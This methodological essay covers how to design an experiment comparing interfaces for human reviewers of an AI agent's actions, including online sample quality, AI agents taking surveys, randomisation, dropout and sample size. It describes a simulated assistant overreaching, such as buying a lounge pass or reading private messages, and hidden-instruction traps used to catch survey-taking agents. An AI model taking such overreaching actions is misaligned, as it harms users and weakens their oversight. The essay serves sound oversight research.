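Some people who sign up for online studies pay little attention. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of data are probably junk, depending on the platform. If 10% of the company's reviewers clicked at random on either screen, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 9, and the company would need about 23% more people to detect it.

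The choice of platform strongly affects data quality. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Platforms with their own pool of participants provided better data than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' pools. This difference was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or of people using AI to help them answer. Platforms with their own pools charged more but were the cheapest once the researchers counted only usable data.

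Other participants lie about who they are. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment platform CloudResearch, and colleagues studied workers with a record of poor data on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks. The team showed these workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian names. The team also found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook, and a buyer inherits the account's good record.

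Traded accounts make repeat participation hard to measure, because a person who returns with a second account looks new. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Related addresses could mean one person with many accounts, or many people in one office.

A reviewer who takes part twice could see both screens, which would defeat the purpose of separate groups. Ferraz and Houf allowed each Prolific account to take part once. Ma and colleagues excluded returning workers, people who left partway through and came back, and anyone who said they had done the study before. Neither approach catches someone who uses a second account and lies about having taken part before.

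### Bots and AI agents

An AI agent can now complete an entire survey by itself, but estimates of how often this happens differ. Gordon and colleagues detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like the work of older scripts than of modern AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% (on Prolific) and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform.

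Part of this gap comes from false alarms, since 2.4% of people the researchers verified in person also failed the tests. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans online too, about 3.7% of the Prolific participants would have been agents. The true figure may be lower, because tired or distracted people at home may fail more often than people in a laboratory.

The low estimate also needs some caution. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study by Gordon and colleagues, employs two of its authors and has not let outside researchers examine the detector. In a trial, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The two studies suggest that a company recruiting 200 reviewers on Prolific in early 2026 would have got between zero and about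 seven AI agents.

These figures may not last if cost has kept agents rare so far. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each complete a survey 40 times. Three ran on an ordinary high-end computer and cost nothing beyond the hardware and electricity. The other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

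A human reviewer can also copy the log into a chatbot and ask whether the action is allowed. The company would then be measuring how well the chatbot catches errors.

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how often Prolific workers use AI to complete studies. They compared Prolific records with ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but AI assistance appeared in only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. These figures cover only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month.

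An average across many kinds of study can be misleading for any one of them. Assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more, and half the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. A study in which participants spend a demanding half-hour checking an agent's work fits that description. Xu and Malkin ran a survey that asked for written answers, and they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% on MTurk of using AI. They inferred this mainly from copying and pasting, so the cases are not confirmed.

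A few reviewers who use a chatbot do little harm to the comparison if both groups have the same proportion of them. Suppose a chatbot catches 95% of faulty actions, and 5% of each group use one. Measured detection would be 66.5% with the log and 76% with the summary, so the difference would shrink from 10 points to 9.5. But a long text log is easier to paste into a chatbot than a page of linked panels, and reviewers may want more help with it, so chatbot use could become a confound. If 15% of the log group and 5% of the summary group used one, the log group would score 69.5% and the difference would fall to 6.5 points.

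### What the safeguards miss

Recent studies have used many safeguards, and each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | Who used it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum approval rate and number of past submissions | Stadler and colleagues | AI users, since researchers approve 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions |
| CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors | Ferraz and Houf | Some agents, and people who pass it and then ask a chatbot |
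| Questions about the instructions | Ferraz and Houf | Chatbots, which answer them easily |
| Traps that are invisible to humans | Ferraz and Houf | Agents that work from an image of the screen |
| Blocking copying, pasting and screenshots | Ma and colleagues | A photo of the screen taken with a phone |
| A promise not to use AI | Stadler and colleagues | Anyone willing to break it |
| A bonus for recording the screen | Stadler and colleagues | The 49 of 60 people who sent no recording |

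Even combined, these measures don't keep out every poor or AI-assisted submission. Stadler and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 99% and 1,000 earlier submissions, and warned that using AI would lead to rejection, but still had to replace eight submissions for poor quality or AI use. Ferraz and Houf excluded only one person for automated responses, which could mean that their defences worked or that they missed others.

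Technical checks for agents are similarly patchy. In the tests by Rilla and colleagues, a hidden instruction caught five of the nine agents every time but never caught the other four. A traffic check by the internet company Cloudflare caught none. The agents differed most clearly from humans in their open-ended answers. *Generative Gap Filling* cites an audit in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of agent runs passed a video-based attention check.

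Completion time is a poor guide to AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users took longer (a median of about 10 minutes, against 6 for everyone else), although the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum time will catch people who click through without reading, but it will miss those who copy text to and from a chatbot.

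Blocking copy and paste can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI. Another problem appeared, with 29.4% giving useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Some participants seem to have disabled the code that recorded their typing. The results might be better on a platform with more conscientious workers.

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. After such a request, the number of suspected AI users on Prolific fell from 4 of 50 to 0 of 50, though this could easily be chance. The request also stopped some AI agents: Anthropic's Claude refused the survey in all 30 attempts after reading it, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30. But a rule has limits if nobody enforces it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned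 AI and in which the researchers had decided about payment, and the researchers had approved all 60.

AI use is especially hard to detect in an experiment with "approve" and "reject" buttons, because a click contains no text to examine. About half the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover. The company should ask reviewers to explain one or two of their decisions in a sentence, and record copying, pasting and switching to other windows. It should tell participants about the recording and apply the same rules to both groups.

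As many checks as possible should happen in the first stage of screening. Turning someone away before assignment changes who the study is about, but it can't make the groups differ. If the company waits until people have used the interfaces, a rule against pasting might remove more people from the log group than from the summary group.

For a smaller study with its own staff, the company could watch people work, in person or over a video call. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) rates supervised settings and those that verify identity as lower risk. But if the company lets staff consult a chatbot at work, banning it from the experiment would make the test less realistic. The company could instead give both groups the same chatbot and record how they use it.

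## Assigning reviewers and keeping the groups comparable

Once the company has a list of suitable reviewers, it has to decide who uses the log and who uses the summary. Assigning them at random prevents systematic differences between the groups, but some methods of random assignment divide people more evenly than others. Even after a perfect random assignment, the groups can stop being comparable if reviewers quit or the company removes some of them from the data.

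### A coin toss for each person

In simple random assignment, a computer in effect tosses a coin for each reviewer. Nothing about the reviewer or earlier ones influences the result, so nobody can predict it. The drawback is that the groups may differ in size. With 40 reviewers, one screen would get 25 or more people about 15% of the time.

Unequal groups cost surprisingly little. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to the sum of 1 divided by each group's size:

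```
20 and 20:  1/20 + 1/20 = 0.100
15 and 25:  1/15 + 1/25 = 0.107   (7% more)
10 and 30:  1/10 + 1/30 = 0.133   (33% more)
```

A split of 15 and 25 would raise the company's standard error only from 7.9 to 8.2 points. The company therefore has little reason to move people into the smaller group or recruit more people for it, and either step would interfere with the random assignment.

Chance also divides people's traits unevenly. Suppose the company fixes the groups at 20 each and recruits from a pool in which half the people are women. Therneau, in *How Many Stratification Factors is "Too Many" to Use*, a report on assigning patients in small cancer trials, shows that the difference between the groups in the number of women then has a variance of npq. Here n is the total number of people, p the share of women and q the share of men. For the company, that is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10, which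 means a standard deviation of 3.2 women. The groups would differ by five or more women about 15% of the time. (If exactly 20 of the 40 recruits are women, the difference has to be an even number, and it is six or more about 11% of the time.)

This does no harm if women and men are equally good at catching errors. An uneven split in experience is more serious because, in the earlier example, people who had used agents before caught 80% of faulty actions and the others caught 60%. If 13 of the 20 people with the summary had used agents before, but only 7 of the 20 with the log, the summary group would score 6 points higher even if the screens were equally good. Larger groups reduce the problem. A typical imbalance in experience would distort the result by 3.2 points with 40 reviewers and by 1.4 points with 200.

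The standard error of 7.9 points already accounts for chance imbalance, because the spread between reviewers includes the gap between experienced and inexperienced ones. Such imbalance makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it toward either screen on average. Balancing the groups in advance can recover some of that precision.

### Blocks and strata

Permuted blocks keep the group sizes nearly equal. The company could divide reviewers into blocks of four in order of arrival, assign two from each block to each screen, and randomly choose one of the six possible orders for each block. The group sizes would then never differ by more than two. Each screen would also get a similar mix of early and late recruits, which helps if the keenest people sign up first.

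Anyone who knows the block size can work out the last assignment in each block. A researcher who admits people in person might then hold that place for someone they consider suitable. Varying the block size at random makes this harder. The problem hardly arises online if software assigns the participants.

Stratified assignment uses separate blocks within each subgroup, or stratum. Suppose that 20 of the 40 reviewers are women and that 16 have used agents before. Balancing both traits requires four strata, and blocks of two might produce this allocation:

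| Stratum | People | Log | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who have used agents | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Women who have not | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Men who have used agents | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Men who have not | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Each screen gets 10 women and 8 experienced people. Every stratum here has an odd number of people, so chance decides which screen gets the extra person in each. In this allocation, each screen gets two of the four extra people, so both groups have 20. In the worst case, all four would go to the same screen and the groups would be 22 and 18.

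Altman and Bland (2005), in *Treatment allocation by minimisation*, warn that stratifying on several variables doesn't work in small trials. Adding traits such as age, education and programming skill soon leaves the company with more strata than people, because each two-level trait doubles the number of strata. A stratum with one person doesn't help balance the groups, because a coin toss decides which screen that person sees.

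Therneau gives a formula for how quickly the benefit disappears. The table below applies it to 40 people, with strata of equal expected size and blocks of two. The last column gives the typical difference between the groups in the number of women (the square root of the average squared difference). Gender is one of the balanced traits in every row except the first.

| Traits balanced | Strata | People per stratum | Typical difference in women |
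|---|---|---|---|
| None, groups of 20 | 1 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

If the company stratified by six traits, it would balance gender less well than if it randomly split people into two groups of 20 without stratifying. Therneau's rule of thumb is that stratification loses about half its benefit for any one trait once there are half as many strata as people. For 40 reviewers, that happens at 20 strata, or between four and five traits.

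### Minimisation

In *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors*, Pocock and Simon (1975) proposed a method, now known as minimisation, that balances each trait separately instead of every combination of traits. The company assigns the first reviewer a screen at random. For each later reviewer, it takes each of their traits in turn and counts how many people who share it are already using each screen. It then adds up the counts for each screen and chooses the one with the lower total.

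Suppose the next reviewer is a woman who has used agents and can program:

| People already assigned | Log | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6 | 4 |
| Have used agents | 3 | 5 |
| Can program | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

She joins the log group. That group already has more women, but the summary group has more people with each of her other two traits. These totals count a woman who can program and has used agents three times, once for each trait. If the totals are equal, the version Therneau describes assigns the new reviewer to the smaller group, or at random if the groups are the same size.

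In Therneau's simulations of 100-person trials, minimisation balanced the groups far better than stratified assignment when there were many traits. With 12 two-level traits, the typical imbalance on a single trait was 1.6 people with minimisation and 7.0 with stratified assignment. With two traits, the imbalances were 0.8 and 1.0, so stratified assignment, the simpler method, was nearly as good.

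The drawback of minimisation is that the earlier assignments determine almost every later one. Researchers can restore some unpredictability by following the rule only most of the time. In Therneau's simulation with 12 traits, following it with 90% probability raised the imbalance only from 1.6 to 2.0, but following it with two-thirds probability raised it to 3.9. Minimisation also complicates the analysis. The shuffling test described earlier treats every split of the 40 scores as equally likely, which is no longer true, so the company would have to repeat the minimisation procedure in each shuffle.

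Minimisation would suit a study of 40 security specialists who differ in several important ways. Stratifying on one or two traits is enough for a larger group of ordinary reviewers.

### Choosing the one or two traits

A trait is worth balancing if it predicts how well people catch errors. In the earlier calculation, a 20-point gap between people who had and had not used agents accounted for 16% of the variance in scores. If women and men differed by 2 points, gender would account for only (2/2)²/25², or 0.2%.

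If these gaps are right, balancing the groups on experience is useful and balancing them on gender is almost pointless, even though gender appears in nearly every table of participants. The contrast between tutors and fingerprint experts suggested that it is better to balance experience of checking than job title.

A small pilot study won't settle which traits to stratify by. With 30 pilot reviewers, half of them experienced, the standard error of the gap between experienced and inexperienced reviewers would be about 9 points, so the company could easily miss a real gap of 15 points. The score on the six-case skill test from the screening stage is probably the best trait to use. Splitting reviewers into high and low scorers, and then by whether they have used agents before, would make four strata.

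Statisticians disagree about whether stratification is necessary. Therneau cites Peto and colleagues, who considered it unnecessary, especially in large trials, because researchers can adjust for imbalances in the analysis. Others have replied that balanced groups give more precise results in trials of the usual size and convince readers more than adjustment alone. Compared with adjustment alone, stratifying on one trait would on average reduce the variance by only about 3% with 40 reviewers and about 0.5% with 200. But it takes almost no effort, and it protects a small study against the occasional very uneven split.

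### Why significance tests are the wrong check

After assigning people to groups, many researchers test whether the groups differ significantly in age, gender and other traits, and take the absence of significant differences as proof that the randomisation worked. *The perils of balance testing in experimental design* (Mutz, Pemantle and Pham, 2017) quotes examples of this from journals in political science, sociology and management.

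The reasoning is circular. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone assigned people to groups. If the company knows that chance did assign them, it learns nothing from the test, a point that Mutz and colleagues credit to a 1994 paper by the statistician Stephen Senn. Any significant difference is then a false alarm, and with ten unrelated traits there is a 40% chance of at least one.

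Groups can also pass the test and still differ enough to distort the result. A split of 13 experienced reviewers in one group and 7 in the other has a p-value of about 0.11, so the groups would count as balanced even though the split distorts the result by 6 points. In a study of 4,000 people, by contrast, a difference of just over 3 percentage points in the share of experienced reviewers would be significant but would distort the result by only 0.6 points.

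Researchers who respond to a failed balance test by adding that trait to the analysis can turn a null result into a significant one, even when they are sincerely trying to correct an imbalance. Mutz and colleagues describe simulated studies in which the treatment had no effect but the p-value fell between 0.05 and 0.10. In half the studies with 50 people, and in about a fifth of those with 400, a researcher could bring the p-value below 0.05 by adding a single irrelevant trait. A trait that had failed a balance test was about three times as likely to do this.

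Discarding studies that fail a balance test removes few false positives. Out of 1,000 studies of treatments that do nothing, about 50 will produce a significant result by chance. Mutz and colleagues calculate that testing the balance of a trait correlated at 0.3 with the outcome would catch 3.9 of those 50, compared with 2.5 for an irrelevant trait.

It is better to choose traits before the study, by how well they predict the outcome. Hansen and Bowers (2008), in *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies*, report the same advice from Senn and two other statisticians. Mutz and colleagues also prove that adjusting for a trait makes the estimate more precise only if the variance the trait explains, divided by the variance left over, exceeds 1/(N(1 − r²)), where N is the number of people and r is the correlation between the trait and the group. For 40 people,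 this threshold is 0.025 if experience is perfectly balanced and 0.027 if the split is 13 and 7. The ratio for experience is 100/525 = 0.19, far above the threshold in both cases, while the ratio for gender is 0.002, far below it.

Mutz and colleagues correctly stress that imbalance raises the threshold, and so is a reason to be more reluctant to add a doubtful trait. This can mislead, because adjusting for a strong predictor helps most when the groups are uneven. With the 13-and-7 split, adjustment would reduce the typical error from 9.4 points to 7.6. A company that had planned to adjust for experience would get this benefit without running any test.

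Mutz and colleagues would also drop tables of participants' traits, since readers may draw the wrong conclusions from them. This seems to go too far, because readers need the table to judge whom the results apply to. The CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals follow, discourage the tests but require the table.

Significance tests make sense when there is doubt about whether the assignment was really random, or when more people have dropped out of one group than the other. Hansen and Bowers developed a single test for all the traits together, which avoids the false alarms that come from testing each trait separately. Faulty software may also produce group sizes that don't fit the intended odds, which researchers can check. But Mutz and colleagues know of only one case in which a balance test helped to uncover a faulty procedure. In most other cases, a description of how the researchers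 assigned people would have been enough. The company can check its procedure before the study by running the assignment software a thousand times and counting the results.

### Four separate studies treated as one experiment

Similar groups are much weaker evidence when researchers have not assigned people at random. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning that best trains a smaller AI model is also easy for people to follow. They compared four kinds of text: the original reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short traces generated by a program and known to be correct.

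Each kind of reasoning had its own study, with 25 people recruited on Prolific. Everyone saw the same five questions and answers but only one kind of reasoning, which they rated on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1 reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Later explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Program-generated traces | 4.84 | 2.31 |

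(The paper calls these figures medians, though they look like averages.)

Bhambri and colleagues call this a between-subjects design, but they don't describe randomly assigning participants to the four studies. They argue that the results are comparable because the participants had similar ages and education. In each study, roughly 45% to 55% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification.

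Similar ages and education are reassuring but don't rule out other differences. Studies that open at different times can attract different people, because the places go to whoever is online or responds fastest to new studies. These people might differ in patience or familiarity with AI, which the comparison doesn't include. With only 25 people in each study, even the reported traits could differ considerably, and no one could tell whether the difference was systematic or due to chance.

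Differences between the samples matter more when the gap in scores is small. R1's original reasoning scored about 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than the other kinds for ease of following. Four samples from the same platform and country are unlikely to differ that much in how generously they rate, so R1's reasoning is probably the hardest to follow. But a slightly more patient sample could account for the 0.26-point gap between summaries and later explanations.

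The participant numbers also conflict, with 125 people in five sets in the introduction but 100 people in four in the abstract and methods. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft, but readers can't rule out that the researchers omitted a fifth group. A single study that randomly assigned participants to the four kinds of reasoning would have cost the same and removed most of these doubts.

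### When reviewers leave

Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable when participants drop out. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, one of their experiments seemed to show that defending one's views on gun control in writing makes people more supportive of restrictions. But 36% of the people who had to write a justification dropped out, compared with nobody in the group that wrote nothing, and most of those who left were opponents of gun control.

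Unequal dropout can also surprise researchers who know about it. Joe and Leif (2020) encountered it on MTurk in *Data Replicada #6* while repeating an experiment on whether scarcity makes people rely less on price when judging quality.

A slow interface could have the same effect on the company's study. Suppose the two screens are equally good, but the summary takes ten seconds to load for each case. The company assigns 100 people to each screen. In each group, 80 are careful and catch 75% of faulty actions, while 20 are careless and catch 25%. Because of the wait, 15 of the careless people in the summary group quit, and nobody else leaves.

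| | Log | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Careful people who finish | 80 | 80 |
| Careless people who finish | 20 | 5 |
| Average detection rate of those who finish | 65% | 72% |

The slow screen appears to be 7 points better because careless reviewers, who would have lowered its average, dropped out. A table of age and gender would probably still look balanced, since it doesn't include carelessness. The only visible warning is that 85 people finished with the slow screen and 100 with the other.

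The company can calculate how much the missing people could have changed the result. If all 15 had caught nothing, the summary group's average would be 61%. If they had caught everything, it would be 76%. So among everyone assigned, the summary group did between 4 points worse and 11 points better, before allowing for ordinary sampling error. This range correctly includes zero, but it is wide even though only 15 of 200 people left.

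Preventing dropout is much better than correcting for it. The company should load the cases in advance and assign people as late as possible, after the consent form, the general instructions and the shared practice cases, so that anyone who quits during those steps hasn't yet been assigned to a group. Pacific Standard reports that Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit partway through. The company should record and publish how many people it assigned to each screen, how many opened it and how many finished.

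### Exclusions and replacements

Researchers can create the same imbalance themselves by removing people from the data. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate this with a hypothetical course that encourages students to vote. Suppose researchers measure interest in politics after the course and compare only students with low interest. Students who are still uninterested after taking the course are especially hard to reach, while the uninterested students who didn't take it include many who would have become interested if they had. The course could then appear to reduce voting even if it increased it.

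The same thing happens if the company excludes reviewers for behaviour that the screen can influence. Suppose nobody drops out, but the company removes everyone who spends less than ten seconds per case. With the log, all 20 careless reviewers click through quickly, so the rule removes them and the group's average rises to 75%. With the slow summary, loading alone takes ten seconds, so the careless reviewers stay and the average remains 65%. The exclusion rule therefore makes the slow summary look 10 points worse, whereas dropout made it look 7 points better. As Montgomery and colleagues point out, this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction.

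The mistake is common even among experienced researchers. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 articles with experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35, the researchers dropped people or adjusted their results based on something the treatment might have affected. In nine, the article's own analyses showed that the treatment had affected it.

Exclusions in studies of AI interfaces deserve the same suspicion. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues removed four of their 129 students for spending too little or too much time per question, which could depend on the format. Four people can't have changed the results much. Dropping the 23 people in Morris and Maes's study who did not believe that their assistant was human would have been far worse, because it would have left only the more trusting half of one group to compare with everyone in the other two.

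Screening before assignment avoids this bias, but the questions can change how people respond to what follows, as they may have done in Morris and Maes's study. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Neutral questions should keep the influence small. If the company still wants to remove people for careless behaviour during the task, it should report the analysis of everyone as its main result and the analysis with exclusions beside it.

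Replacing people who leave or whom the researchers exclude doesn't make the groups comparable again. In the example of the slow screen, the company might keep recruiting until 100 people had finished with each interface. It would have to assign about 118 people to the summary, and the 100 who finished would include about 94 careful ones. Their average would still be 72%, and the difference in group sizes, the only visible sign of the problem, would be gone.

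In *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a film recommender that had a single AI agent with one that had several. They assigned people at random and replaced invalid or incomplete submissions until each group had 50 people. Some attention checks came before the task, where they could not bias the comparison, but others came after it. The paper does not report how many people they replaced in each group. If talking to several agents was more tiring, the final groups could differ in patience, and their equal sizes would hide this.

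### A permission study that topped up one group

Yan's comparison of three permission designs has several of these problems, and Yan published enough detail to examine each separately. On 4 and 5 August 2026, Yan recruited US residents through the online platform UserTesting and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

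One group decided on all 18 actions, and another decided on the ten that an AI model had forwarded to it, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rule-writers first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information). They then saw prompts only for actions under an "ask" rule.

| | Decided everything | Model decided first | Wrote rules |
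|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Of these, assigned at random | 34 | 44 | 16 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average decision time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rule-writers mostly postponed their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were then asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 individually. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreaching actions, but just 10 of 35 people chose it.

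Rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Yan treats this difference as an association only, not as evidence that writing rules makes people more willing to approve each request, because the rule-writers' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Rule-writers who firmly objected to an action could choose "never", and those refusals were not counted in the 66.8%. People with the same objections in the other group had to refuse each request themselves, which lowered that group's approval rate. The share of all overreach that each group blocked doesn't have this problem, because it counts every action for every person.

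Yan received 121 complete submissions. The first 100 came from people the software had assigned at random to one of the three designs. Yan then applied exclusion rules, fixed in advance, for the time people took and how they answered the survey. This left 94 people, in groups of 34, 44 and 16. Yan later recruited 21 more people for the rule-writing group alone, and 19 of them passed the same rules.

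If each design had the same odds, a split at least as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The exclusions can't easily explain it. Even if all six people excluded at that stage had been rule-writers, the split would have been 34, 44 and 22, which is still unlikely (about 3%). The software may have used unequal odds or had a fault, or rule-writers may have quit more often than the others. Yan counts only complete submissions, so readers can't check whether they did. But if about 44 people had started with each design, some 28 rule-writers would have had to quit, which seems a lot for four extra questions.

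Yan reports the main result both with and without the later recruits, which shows what the extra people added:

| Overreach blocked by rule-writers, compared with | Random sample only (94 people) | Everyone (113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who decided everything | −25.0 points (−40.2 to −9.8) | −20.1 points (−32.1 to −8.1) |
| People whose model decided first | −19.0 points (−33.5 to −4.4) | −14.5 points (−25.8 to −3.2) |

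The 19 extra people made the confidence intervals about a fifth narrower, as expected from a larger group. They also made the rule-writers look better. The two sets of results imply that the later recruits blocked about 9 points more overreach than the first 16 rule-writers. That gap could easily be chance, since its standard error would be between 8 and 9 points. It could also mean that the later recruits were different from the first 16, but nobody else joined at the same time to compare them with.

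The exclusions can't have created the main finding, that rule-writers in the random sample blocked clearly less overreach than either of the other groups. Even if all eight excluded people had been the least favourable cases, with the rule-writers blocking everything and the people in the deciding group blocking nothing, the rule-writers would still have blocked at least 7 points less. Quitting is harder to dismiss because its extent is unknown. If the rule-writers who left were mostly impatient, those who stayed should have been better than average, and the true disadvantage would be larger than the study found. If those who left were mostly worried about what the assistant might do, the disadvantage would be smaller.

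Yan could have gained precision and kept random assignment by continuing to assign people to all three designs. If the 19 extra people had been spread evenly, and Yan had compared people only with others from the same recruitment period, the intervals would have become about 12% narrower instead of about 20%. If the company ends up with too few people on one screen, it should likewise keep assigning new recruits to both screens at random. It can raise the odds of getting the screen with too few people, as long as some new recruits still get the other and the analysis accounts for the change. Before recruiting anyone else, it should check how many people opened each screen but never finished, because that could be why the group is small.

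## Deciding how many reviewers and cases are needed

The number of reviewers the company needs depends mostly on the smallest difference between its two screens that it wants to be able to detect. Halving that difference quadruples the number of reviewers, so no number would be enough to detect every difference, however small.

### The smallest difference that would change the decision

According to the Wharton business school's *Guidelines for Stat Power Sample Size* (2021), researchers should decide the smallest effect they want to detect before collecting data. No single figure suits every field, because expected effects depend on each field's theory and earlier results.

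When the choice is between two products, costs can determine the smallest difference the study needs to detect. Suppose the company's staff review 10,000 actions a year, of which 100 are faulty, and each fault they miss costs $1,000 to fix. The summary costs $10,000 a year more to run than the log, so it breaks even if reviewers using it catch ten more faults a year, a gain of 10 points in the detection rate. With a smaller gain, the company would keep the log even if it were certain the summary was better, so it has no reason to pay for a study that could detect a gain of 3 points. If the summary also slowed people down, the break-even point would be higher.

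The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. The company should recruit enough people to bring this difference down to the break-even point.

The calculations below use accuracy over all 12 cases, half of which are faulty. If the summary lowers false alarms by as much as it raises detection, accuracy also rises by 10 points.

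### From a difference to a number of people

Suppose average accuracy is about 75%, and reviewers' underlying accuracy (what each would score over thousands of cases) has a standard deviation of 10 points. A reviewer's score on 12 cases also depends on luck. A single judgement scores either 0 or 100, so when the average is 75, its variance is 75 × 25 = 1,875. Differences between reviewers account for 10² = 100 of this, and luck accounts for the other 1,775.

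```
Variance of one reviewer's score:   σ² = 100 + 1,775/12 = 248
Standard deviation of the scores:   σ = √248 = 15.7 points
Variance of the difference between two groups of n:  σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n
Standard error of the difference:   σ × √(2/n)
```

A result is statistically significant when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the true difference δ (delta) must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

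```
δ = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n),  so  n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

To detect 10 points:   n = 15.7 × 248/10² = 39 per group
To detect 5 points:    n = 15.7 × 248/5² = 156 per group
With 20 per group:     δ = 2.80 × 15.7 × √(2/20) = 14 points
```

The original plan of 20 people per screen could reliably detect only a gain of about 14 points. If the true gain were 10 points, the study would find it about half the time. (The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Allowing for the fact that the company must estimate it adds about one person per group.)

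The number of reviewers needed can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the size of the difference. In the earlier example, detection rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, so detecting a 10-point gain needs 15.7 × 625/100, or about 99 people per group, in line with the earlier estimate of 200 in total. Detection rates vary more than accuracy because they are based on six cases instead of 12. They also depend on how readily people reject, whereas a suspicious reviewer's accuracy changes less because wrongly rejecting correct cases partly offsets the gain from catching more faulty ones.

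Measuring accuracy doesn't always require fewer people, however. If the summary raised detection by 10 points and left false alarms unchanged, accuracy would rise by only 5 points, and the company would need 156 people per group to pick up that difference. It should calculate the group size needed for every measure that its decision depends on and use the largest.

The company's assumptions would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 16.7 points for ten cases, which is higher than in one published study. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's help with fact-checking. Each of the 233 people in the analysis judged the same ten claims using only one version. The standard deviation of accuracy within the groups was 10 to 14 points.

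The company's figures therefore look cautious. One reason is that some claims were very easy and others very hard, so chance affected scores less than if all had been equally difficult. Everyone also saw the same AI advice before deciding, which probably made their answers more alike. With a standard deviation of 12 points, 23 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. But the company's reviewers would have no AI verdict to follow and might differ more, so it would be unwise to plan on groups that small.

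### More people or more cases each

Giving each reviewer more cases reduces the effect of chance on their score but not the differences between reviewers. With 24 cases, the variance of a reviewer's score falls from 248 to 100 + 1,775/24 = 174, and the company needs 28 reviewers per group instead of 39. Even with unlimited cases, it would need 16 per group.

Which combination of reviewers and cases takes the least reviewer time depends on how long it takes to prepare each reviewer. The table is based on ten minutes of instructions and practice per reviewer and, as before, 33 seconds per case.

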